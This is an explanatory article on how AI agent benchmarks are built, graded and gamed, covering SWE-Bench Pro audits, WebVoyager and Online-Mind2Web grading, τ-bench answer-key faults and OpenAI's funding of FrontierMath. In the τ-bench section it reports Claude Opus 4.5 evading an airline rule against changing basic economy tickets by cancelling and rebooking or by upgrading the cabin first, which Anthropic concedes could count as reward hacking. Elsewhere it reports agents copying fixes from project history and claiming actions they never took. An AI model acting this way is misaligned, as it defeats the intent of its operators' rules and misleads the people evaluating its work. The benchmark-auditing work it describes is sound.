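OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It has 1,865 tasks, and the original fixes average 107 lines of code across four files. Vendors usually report scores on a public set of 731 tasks. To limit contamination, Scale AI took these from projects whose licences require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms, which it hoped would deter AI companies from training on it. It also kept the other tasks private. Of these, 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale AI is holding back 858 for its own later use. Its staff added a list of requirements to each task to deal with unstated details such as function names.

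OpenAI had run its memorisation check on Pro before recommending it. The check found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The post does not mention any comparable review of Pro's tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's review posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement, examines 100 random tasks with help from Claude and urges readers not to switch to Pro. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so neither checked this. In another, the tests preserved a bug from the original project, so a correct solution would fail. The tests often barely checked the required behaviour, which would make scores too high, whereas OpenAI had mostly complained that Verified's tests failed correct work. The review was one person's work and relied partly on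 a model's judgment, but it quoted specific tasks that anyone could look up.

The best score on Pro's public set still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came from changes in how the test was run. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's first runs, but the company's results page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, now also lists it at 41.8%. The earlier runs capped spending and stopped agents after 50 turns, while later ones allow 250 turns with no spending cap. The looser limits probably explain most of the 18-point difference, although the model's reasoning setting may have changed too. The 80.3% came from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, so the first and last scores differ in who ran the test as well as in the model.

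OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and some models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task where the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

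The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and some of them may be broken. But the engineers saw only tasks already under suspicion, so there is no way to tell how often they would have found fault with ordinary ones.

The 80.3% looks odd beside the audit because it is higher than the share of tasks that either review found free of disabling faults. Fable 5 passed 587 tasks, but the engineers found no such fault in only 482, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Lenient tests could explain many of these passes, since the engineers named them as the main fault in about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the tests or the description should have caused an agent to fail even if it did good work. Using the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 26 such passes remain. A capable agent can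 sometimes infer an unstated requirement from nearby code, but it may also remember the fix or copy it from the project's history, which the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had caught some models doing on this benchmark.

### A rival in front both times

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the leading score of 80.9% in February, though OpenAI's post gave the figure without naming the model. OpenAI led on Pro, the test it recommended instead, according to the companies' own figures. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a tracker of published scores, lists 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's lead was doubtful because these scores came from different setups and Opus 4.5 scored higher than both GPT-5.2 models in Scale AI's own runs.

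By July there was no such doubt about the published scores. In June Anthropic had announced a score of 80.3% for Fable 5, while its older Claude Opus 4.8 had 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the day after it retracted its recommendation, and the strongest version, Sol, scored 64.6%. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on a widely read programming blog, Willison (2026) suggested that Fable 5's large lead might help explain why the audit had appeared the day before GPT-5.6 was released.

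The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI did not hide the result. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) still includes SWE-Bench Pro, with Sol more than 15 points behind Fable 5 and Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. If OpenAI had wanted only to bury a bad score, it could have left out the row and cited the audit as the reason. But readers who had heard about the audit the day before had a reason to discount that row, although the table does not mention the problem.

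OpenAI was probably right on the substance both times. Its examples can be checked against public code, and it admitted in the February post that its own models had memorised parts of the test. The LessWrong review had also found serious faults in Pro, and a reader who commented there described an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, which does not sell a competing model, had removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI acted, because agents could copy answers. OpenAI also uses coding scores in safety decisions, which gives it its own reason to stop relying on a bad test.

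Retiring a benchmark can change the rankings even when the retirement is justified. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Fable 5 still came first, with 77. If OpenAI had made the same replacement, it would have looked self-serving, however good the reasons.

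The stronger objection to leaving the decision with OpenAI is that outsiders cannot work out how its findings affect the ranking. Sol solved about 472 tasks on Pro (64.6%), and Fable 5 solved about 585 (80%) in OpenAI's table, a difference of 113. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken. It is therefore arithmetically possible, though unlikely, that Fable 5's whole lead came from broken tasks. It is just as possible that the broken tasks held Fable 5 back and its real lead is larger. A list of the broken tasks, with each model's result on them, would settle this. OpenAI published its findings and some examples, but not a verdict for each task.

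OpenAI also chose where to start its audits. The February review looked at tasks that an OpenAI model had failed, whose faults could have been lowering OpenAI's score. That was a sensible way to find impossible tests, but a competitor might have started with tasks that OpenAI's models passed suspiciously easily. OpenAI abandoned the test in February without notice, whereas SPEC announced months of overlap between its old and new processor suites. Other companies could keep using the test, and Anthropic was still reporting results on it in June.

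Scale AI still keeps its SWE-Bench Pro ranking online, but the leading companies seem to be moving on from the test. In September 2026, Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, reported on its page *SWE-bench Pro* that it had found no Pro score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. In some announcements, companies now give more space to their internal coding tests, which outsiders cannot run.

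### An audit trail for every score

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) draws the general rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" from the two reversals. Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to say how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the ranking should show a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on private tests.

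The disclosure reports of the 1990s described how a vendor had run a database test. Ganhotra's trail would show how good the test is, which matters more for SWE-bench because its tasks were never written as exam questions. It would also show buyers what is already known about the test. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement in April 2026 included a note about evidence of memorisation on Pro, two months after OpenAI had recommended Pro partly because it seemed less contaminated. Anthropic attached a similar note to its scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still presented the scores as headline results.

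Future models may train on any published list of unstated requirements. This would do little harm for Pro's public tasks, since the original fixes are already public, but it could defeat the purpose of withholding the 858 tasks that Scale AI keeps private. A trusted outsider could check those and publish only the totals. The February audit needed at least six engineers for each of 138 tasks, which small research groups that create benchmarks can rarely afford. If vendors pay instead, their choice of what to examine will still shape the findings, although rivals could dispute the verdicts task by task.

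OpenAI met much of this standard in 2024, when it released its reviewers' ratings for all 1,699 tasks. A second score for Pro would cover the 482 to 531 public tasks that OpenAI's reviewers did not judge broken. OpenAI already had what it needed to calculate that score for its own models, and could have printed it beside the 64.6% in the GPT-5.6 table.

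## WebVoyager: browser agents graded by their own makers

Anyone can rerun the test programs that come with SWE-bench, but a browser agent that looks up a flight or a price on a live website usually leaves nothing for a program to check. A person or a model has to review what the agent did and decide whether it succeeded. For many of the scores used to launch browser agents in 2024 and 2025, the agent's own maker arranged that grading.

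Most of those scores came from WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 websites. One task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write most of the tasks from human examples, then checked that the websites contained the answers. Only 22.3% of the tasks have answers that stay the same even in the short term. The rest are open-ended or depend on changing facts such as ticket prices.

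He and colleagues therefore relied mainly on human graders, who saw every screenshot and action and marked each run as a success or a failure. These graders gave the team's own agent a score of 59.1%. As a cheaper alternative, the team showed the screenshots and the agent's final answer to GPT-4V, a model that can read images. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 85.3% of 300 tasks, about as closely as people agreed with one another. But the score depended on which model was the judge. For the same runs of an agent built on GPT-4o, GPT-4V gave 55.5% and GPT-4o gave 64.1%. The team tried three models as judges, and each gave its highest score to the agent built on itself.

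### Scores near 90%

In late 2024 Browser Use, which makes an open-source browser agent, announced a score of 89.1% on WebVoyager. Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, says the company removed 55 tasks, leaving 586, and moved the dates in expired travel tasks forward by a year. Those numbers add up to 641, and Zunic does not account for the other two of the benchmark's 643 tasks. If every missing task counted as a failure, the score would be about 81%.

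The grading probably mattered more. Zunic considered the automatic judge poor and let it answer "unknown" when it was unsure. Staff then reviewed the runs marked "unknown" or "failed" and corrected the verdicts. Zunic mentions no review of the passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later compared WebVoyager's judge with human graders on another test. Running on GPT-4o, the judge passed 45% of the runs that people had failed and failed 24% of those that people had passed.

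Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks. A judge with those error rates passes about 53 of the 70 good runs and 13 or 14 of the 30 bad ones. The resulting score of about 67% is close to the true 70% because the errors nearly cancel. If staff then change the 17 good runs that the judge failed to passes, and leave the existing passes unchanged, the score rises above 83%. The error rates come from a different agent, so the example shows the direction of the bias in Browser Use's method but not its size. The company published its test code and the list of removed tasks, and promised to make its hand-labelled verdicts more transparent.

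In January 2025, OpenAI announced that Operator, its browser agent, had scored 87% on WebVoyager, and called most of the benchmark's tasks "relatively simple". According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the company dropped 35 broken tasks, leaving 608, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The agent had one attempt at each task and up to 200 steps, compared with the 15 that He and colleagues had allowed. OpenAI didn't list the dropped tasks or attach the runs, but it warned that scores obtained at different times, with different tasks removed, might not be comparable. Going by the number of tasks each company removed, at least 20 counted towards Operator's score but not Browser Use's.

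Scores reported for other companies' agents were in the same range. Kura AI announced 87%, and The Decoder reports up to 90.5% for Google's Project Mariner. Skyvern announced 85.85% and put all its runs online, so outsiders could check its verdicts one by one.

### Online-Mind2Web

Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, doubted these results. For *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025), they built a deliberately crude agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. It solved 51% of 100 randomly chosen WebVoyager tasks.

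They then assembled a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They started from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks written by crowdworkers, but 47% of the 650 tasks they checked were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related test and wrote 75 new ones, avoiding vague tasks and websites that block bots. A person needs at most five steps for the 83 easy tasks and at least eleven for the 74 hard ones. In a sample of 100 tasks, the crude search agent solved 22% overall, about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

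Xue and colleagues ran six agents, starting each task on a given website and telling the agents not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which lists what the task requires, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then judges the run from those and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's final answer because agents sometimes describe things they never did.

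| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Browser Use had scored 89.1% on WebVoyager, ahead of Operator's 87%. Here it scored less than half as much as Operator. The older Claude system fell to 29.0%, from the roughly 56% implied by Kura AI's comparison.

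Generous grading can't explain the whole fall in scores, because the tasks were also harder and the agents couldn't use Google. Operator still solved 83.1% of the easy tasks, so difficulty could explain most of its fall. Browser Use's much larger fall is harder to explain that way. Xue and colleagues suspect that WebVoyager's judge, which reads the final answer, had accepted invented answers.

SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as most of the newer systems. The Ohio State group had an interest in that finding because SeeAct was its own agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton comparison, supports the finding. SeeAct with GPT-5 had the best result on the same test, 42.3%, and Browser Use's best was 40.0%.

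WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini and on 83.6% when it used GPT-4o. It scored every agent too low with o4-mini and too high with GPT-4o. Operator's two scores differed by 13.5 points.

A judge's accuracy also seems to depend on who measures it. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in its creators' tests, but 73.9% when Xue and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o. WebJudge's agreement fell to 72% and 64% on two sets of runs labelled for Rosset and colleagues, whose own judge reached 81% and 88%. Longer runs may partly explain this, because WebVoyager's judge agreed with people less often as Operator took more steps.

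### A test that changes under the agents

SPEC could give every computer maker the same source code, but nobody can give every agent vendor the same Booking.com. Websites change their menus, shops stop selling products, travel dates pass, and security services block some automated visitors but not others. A vendor that wants a meaningful score has to repair the task list, and a vendor testing six months later will find different tasks broken. Moving a flight search forward by a year barely changes the task's wording, but the agent then has different flights to search.

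The alternatives have drawbacks too. Saved copies of web pages don't change, but they limit an agent to the route somebody recorded. Working replicas allow exploration but cover only a few websites. A test can also use only questions whose answers never change, but that rules out most bookings and purchases. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. That puts one party in charge of updating the test, but scores from different years are still based on partly different tasks.

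### Correct work marked as failure

Graders also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a July 2026 audit of 150 runs recorded as failures on five web and desktop tests. WebVoyager was not among the five, which mostly use programmed checks. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

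The audit found 23 wrong verdicts in 150 runs (15.3%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing. Another had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate ranged from 0 of 24 runs on WorkArena, a test of office workflows, to 5 of 23 on the web test WebArena. An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (2025), also found that rule-based graders tend to understate web agents' success. The two studies are not independent, because 93 of the audited runs came from the earlier study's collection.

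*Back to Basics* (2026) compares programmed checks with a model judge on 3,689 runs of web agents. In a sample of runs that only one of the two had passed, a human reviewer usually agreed with the grader that passed the run. The reviewer agreed with the judge's pass in 34 of 36 cases and with the programmed checks' pass in 19 of 24.

The July audit did not examine any runs marked as passes, so it cannot show whether scores are too low overall. For an agent that scored 60%, changing 10.7% of its failures to passes would add about 4 points. If 7% of its passes were also wrong, correcting them would subtract about the same amount.

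Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, did check whether runs scored as passes had really succeeded. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 90.6% under WebVoyager's own judge and 71.0% when their stricter judge graded the same runs. Microsoft's model, Fara-7B, fell further, from 74.6% to 37.9%. The stricter judge rarely passed a run that people had failed, but it rejected nearly a third of those that people had passed, so the true rates probably lie between the two judges' scores.

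### Where scores stand in late 2026

Online-Mind2Web has become the usual test for browser agents, and its human-graded scores have risen steeply. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and a November 2025 version of Navigator, an agent from the start-up Yutori, at 78.7%. A later version of Navigator has 97.3%, one task behind the leader, an agent called Handoff, at 97.67%. The later version scored higher under outside grading than in Yutori's own evaluation, which gave it 94.5% (Yutori, 2026).

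Careerflow, a firm that sells data labelling, does the human grading. Kohli (2026) announced its appointment on 1 July in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. The vendor pays $3,500 for a review of all 300 runs, and Careerflow donates part of the fee to the Ohio State group. Several reviewers judge each run, and Careerflow says it has no stake in the outcome. The listed fee does not vary with the score, but the firm depends on vendors for repeat business, and the test's maintainers now benefit from each paid submission.

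An earlier job shows how closely a grader can work with a vendor. In February, Jain (2026) announced in *Online Mind2Web* that an agent called Blink had scored 100%. Careerflow, which graded the runs, says it sent Blink's makers daily reports and suggested improvements to the agent. One reviewer noticed that the agent had used a list of top buys for 2026 when the task asked for 2025, and flagged it "for the team to decide on", apparently meaning Blink's team. In another run, the required chart was just off the screen, so the reviewers marked the task for a rerun. Careerflow does not say how many tasks Blink reran or what it decided about the list. Scoring 100% after feedback and reruns is different from solving 300 tasks in one attempt each. The five results on Careerflow's page do not include Blink's.

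Browser Use still grades itself, but more openly than in 2024. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% on all 300 tasks, and the company has published the prompts, results and verdicts. It had a fair reason to build a new judge, since the standard one relies on screenshots and tends to treat data that an agent has extracted with code as invented. But it also used this judge to guide an automated search for a better harness, and such a search can favor harnesses that exploit the judge's mistakes. Müller acknowledges the risk of overfitting and says the search used only part of the data.

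Müller's comparison with rivals is less careful. It lists 81% for the web agent company TinyFish, but TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%* gives that figure for hard tasks alone. TinyFish reports 89.9% for the whole test. Müller also lists 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and objects that OpenAI published neither its judge nor its task-level results. Desktop agents have similar problems, and vendors report conflicting figures for one desktop test, OSWorld 2.0.

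Independent reruns have not kept up. Princeton's team has paused adding new models to its results page, *Online Mind2Web*, according to a notice there. WebJudge is free, but at 85.7% agreement it would differ from people on about 43 of 300 runs, too many to rank leading agents that are one task apart. Human graders also miss failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed them their judge's reasoning, the graders changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

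The best human-graded score has risen by 36 points since Operator's 61.3% in 2025, but the graders have also changed. The OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* provides the human verdicts for each task. If Careerflow regraded Operator's old runs under its current procedure, comparing the results with those verdicts would show how much of the rise, if any, comes from the new graders.

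## τ-bench: a customer-service test changed by the agents that took it

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released a benchmark for them in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. A program grades the agent by checking the record it leaves in the company's database. This avoids the disputes over verdicts that surrounded WebVoyager, because no human or model has to judge the result. The scores still drifted, because vendors changed the test conditions and the answer key was often wrong.

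In each task, a language model plays a customer, following a script that the agent never sees. One scripted customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these two requests is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent has the company's written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes only if the two are identical and its messages contain any figures the customer needed.

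This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Sierra's developers tried to ensure that by having a GPT-4 agent attempt the tasks, reading the runs, and rewriting the customer's script until they saw no ambiguity.

### Succeeding every time

A company that handles millions of calls needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

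To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it n times, count the c successes, and divide the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes by the number of ways to choose k from all the attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Six successes in eight attempts give 75% for k = 1, 54% for k = 2, 21% for k = 4 and zero for k = 8.

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt (pass^1) and about 25% in all eight attempts (pass^8). If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o failed mostly on certain tasks and solved others nearly every time. An impossible task, which every agent always fails, lowers pass^1 and pass^k by the same proportion, so a large gap between them is a sign of an unreliable agent rather than a bad answer key.

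Sierra says pass^k pushed Anthropic and others to train models for consistency, though Sierra has an interest in its own test being influential. Anthropic's launch figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are averages over five attempts, which is pass^1, although the same attempts could also have been used to estimate pass^5.

### Prompts written for the test

Anthropic's February 2025 launch notes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet say that it added a prompt to the airline policy encouraging the model to write down its plans as it worked, and raised the step limit from 30 to 100 to make room for them. Most runs still finished within 30 steps, so the higher limit probably made little difference.

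The prompt mattered more, judging by Anthropic's separate experiments with a "think" tool, which gives the model a place to reason between actions. The tool alone raised the same model's airline score somewhat. The model scored highest, by a wide margin, when it had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about the task. Anthropic attributed this to the complexity of the airline's rules.

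The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's technical report published with the model in November 2025, describes more additions. By then Sierra had released τ²-bench, which kept the shop and the airline and added a telecom company whose customers also have to act, for instance by switching on mobile data. Anthropic gave Claude an extra prompt to address mistakes the model was known to make with the standard prompt. It also added to the simulated telecom customer's prompt, because that customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly.

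Fixing the simulated customer helps every agent that takes the test. The extra prompt for Claude is closer to the special compiler settings that IBM once used for two programs out of ten. A business would also write instructions to correct its agent's habits, so the score is realistic in that sense, but it measures the model together with a prompt tuned for this kind of task. Anthropic disclosed the prompt but did not publish a score without it. Its summary table lists 88.9% for Opus 4.5 and 85.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the shop tasks, without noting what prompt Gemini had.

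Independent testers can make mistakes with prompts too. Princeton's researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

### The agent that did nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses and never changed the database. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks.

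GPT-4o must therefore have failed at least one of those 19 tasks on average, presumably by making a change it should have refused. The tasks do test restraint, but the grader can't distinguish an agent that understood the rules from one that understood nothing. An airline score of 50% is only 12 points above what an agent would get by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues also found that in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, an agent could pass by copying the whole database into its reply, because the grader only searched the text for the right words.

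The answer key also failed agents that had acted correctly. In *SABER*, a review of every task conducted for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that errors capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. In one airline task, the key required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation and the customer wanted neither. In a shop task, the key required exchanging an item for itself. The customers' scripts were too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", although the key accepted only one of them.

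### Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

Under the airline's policy, a passenger cannot modify a basic economy booking. Opus 4.5 sometimes got around this rule when simulated customers asked for a change. In some runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates. In others it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, whose tickets can be modified, and then changed the flights. For the upgrade, it relied on a line in the policy stating that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The correct response in the answer key was a refusal, so the grader marked these runs as failures, although an agent that did nothing would have passed.

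Anthropic gave two rather different accounts of the upgrade route. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and offers it as evidence that the model had outgrown the test, but concedes that in other settings it could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives. The more critical system card describes the route as complying with the policy's wording to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and warns businesses to write their own policies more precisely. In its reasoning, the model had called one customer's situation, a death in the family, "heartbreaking".

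Sierra's material partly supports Opus 4.5. Yao and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy ticket, then offers to cancel it and book another because the customer bought it less than 24 hours earlier. When Amazon's reviewers went through the answer key, they also accepted cancelling and rebooking in one task and upgrading before a change in another. The policy did not plainly forbid either route, and an agent could not have known from the policy alone when either would match the answer key.

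### The corrected versions

Anthropic wrote a version of the airline tasks that corrected the loopholes and other faults in the setup and grading, and submitted its fixes to Sierra. Amazon released its own revision, τ-Bench Verified, which covers the airline and the shop. Airline scores rose under both versions, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Corrected by | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
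|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | Amazon | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Amazon | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Amazon | 49.3% | 58.5% |

Opus 4.5 had been level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and led it by ten points on the corrected ones. A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%, which would make its gain larger. Anthropic's corrections helped its newest model most. The company may have fitted the test to the model whose failures it was studying, or a wrong answer key may lower the score most for a model that gets more of the tasks right.

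Amazon's results make the second explanation more plausible. GPT-5, which Amazon doesn't make, gained 33.6 points and went from last to first among the three models Amazon tested. In the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly overtook GPT-5 for the lead, so the revision did not favour one company throughout. These reversals are small, since six points on 50 airline tasks is a difference of three tasks, even if Amazon averaged three runs.

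Amazon had a different interest in the revision, because it published the corrected tasks together with SABER, a safeguard that makes an agent ask for confirmation before it changes the database. Amazon described SABER's gains as consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but its own figures show that SABER raised GPT-5's score on the airline tasks by 17.3 points before the corrections and only 3.1 points after them.

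Sierra made the final decisions about the official test and released τ³-bench in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the repairs to Amazon's audit and to outside contributors, with several from Anthropic. The project's code page, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 fixes. Sierra sells agents, but the leading models on its test come from other companies, so it has less reason than Anthropic to care which of them scores highest.

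Researchers at Princeton took a simpler approach and dropped the faulty tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults and links to results for the other 26, which the team uses for its main comparisons. The best agent solved 58.8% of the full set (*Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 83.1% of the reduced set (*Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Dropping tasks avoids arguments over the right answers, but it leaves a very small test in which each task is worth almost four percentage points.

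Princeton keeps its old and new scores on separate, labelled pages, but other sites are less careful. In 2026, LLM Stats still ranked 23 models on the original test on its *TAU-bench Airline* page, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first at 70.0%. Anthropic gives the same figure for the airline section of τ²-bench, so the ranking may mix two versions of the benchmark. Someone who compares that 70.0% with a recent score of 85% could easily mistake the effect of a new answer key for progress. Sierra now describes scores above 80% on the older tasks as routine.

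### Repairing the test or fitting it to the agent

A vendor that studies its model's failures will find both mistakes in the test and places where the model merely behaves unusually. The $150 certificate was a mistake regardless of what any agent did, because the answer key conflicts with the policy, as anyone can check. Correcting such mistakes improves a test even when the vendor proposing the correction has a stake in the result.

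Some of Amazon's other corrections are harder to defend. In one booking task, the revised answer key accepts 0, 3, 6 or 9 checked bags, on the grounds that real agents may arrive at different totals. If the customer never asked for bags, an agent that adds nine still passes. Amazon could have removed the ambiguity without making the grading more lenient by stating the number of bags in the customer's script.

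With the basic economy ticket, Sierra could likewise accept the upgrade route in the answer key or rewrite the policy to rule it out. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a change. Rewriting the policy would keep the task a test of whether an agent follows a company's rules, while changing the key would make it partly a test of how well an agent finds exceptions to them and would benefit the model that prompted the correction. Either fix would be fairer than failing an agent for something the written policy allowed. Anthropic does not say in the system card which fix it made in its own version.

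Amazon's corrections probably left most undeserved passes in place. Four airline tasks that used to require no database change now require one, and four others that used to require a change no longer do, so the agent that did nothing would probably score about as well as before.

Anthropic was cautious with its corrected score of 87.8%. In the main results table, it gave the score only in a footnote, and it advised against using the airline section to compare models. But it reported results on the corrected tasks only for Claude models. It did better with BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research test in the same system card. After rewriting the instructions for that test's grader, Anthropic regraded stored runs of both its own models and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, level with the best result for Opus 4.5.

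## FrontierMath: a test paid for by a company it measured

FrontierMath is a mathematics test that models take with a coding tool, so it is a less typical agent benchmark than τ-bench, but its sponsorship is unusually well documented. OpenAI paid for the test, owns most of it and has its own models scored on it.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. A model being tested can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Software checks the answer, so there is little dispute about grading, but people have argued about who could see the solutions and who ran the test.

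### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement from January 2025, gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly who had paid.

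Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November launch. OpenAI gave it only in time for its 20 December announcement of o3, which it reported had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Other models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many contributors learned of the arrangement from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or use shared online editors. These precautions kept the problems from every AI company except OpenAI, which owned them. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", since the problems were left unpublished so that no developer would see them.

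Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. But Epoch AI conceded in its statement that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, though it had told only some of them.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Commenters wanted the promise in writing, though one contributing mathematician doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others objected that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If it holds the problems, it can score many small experimental models and keep the changes that help, while a rival gets a score from Epoch AI only for a finished model. An OpenAI researcher answered that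 the company had downloaded the problems long after it froze o3's training data and had looked at the scores only after choosing which version to announce, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI had played no part in OpenAI's December run. In its method notes, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

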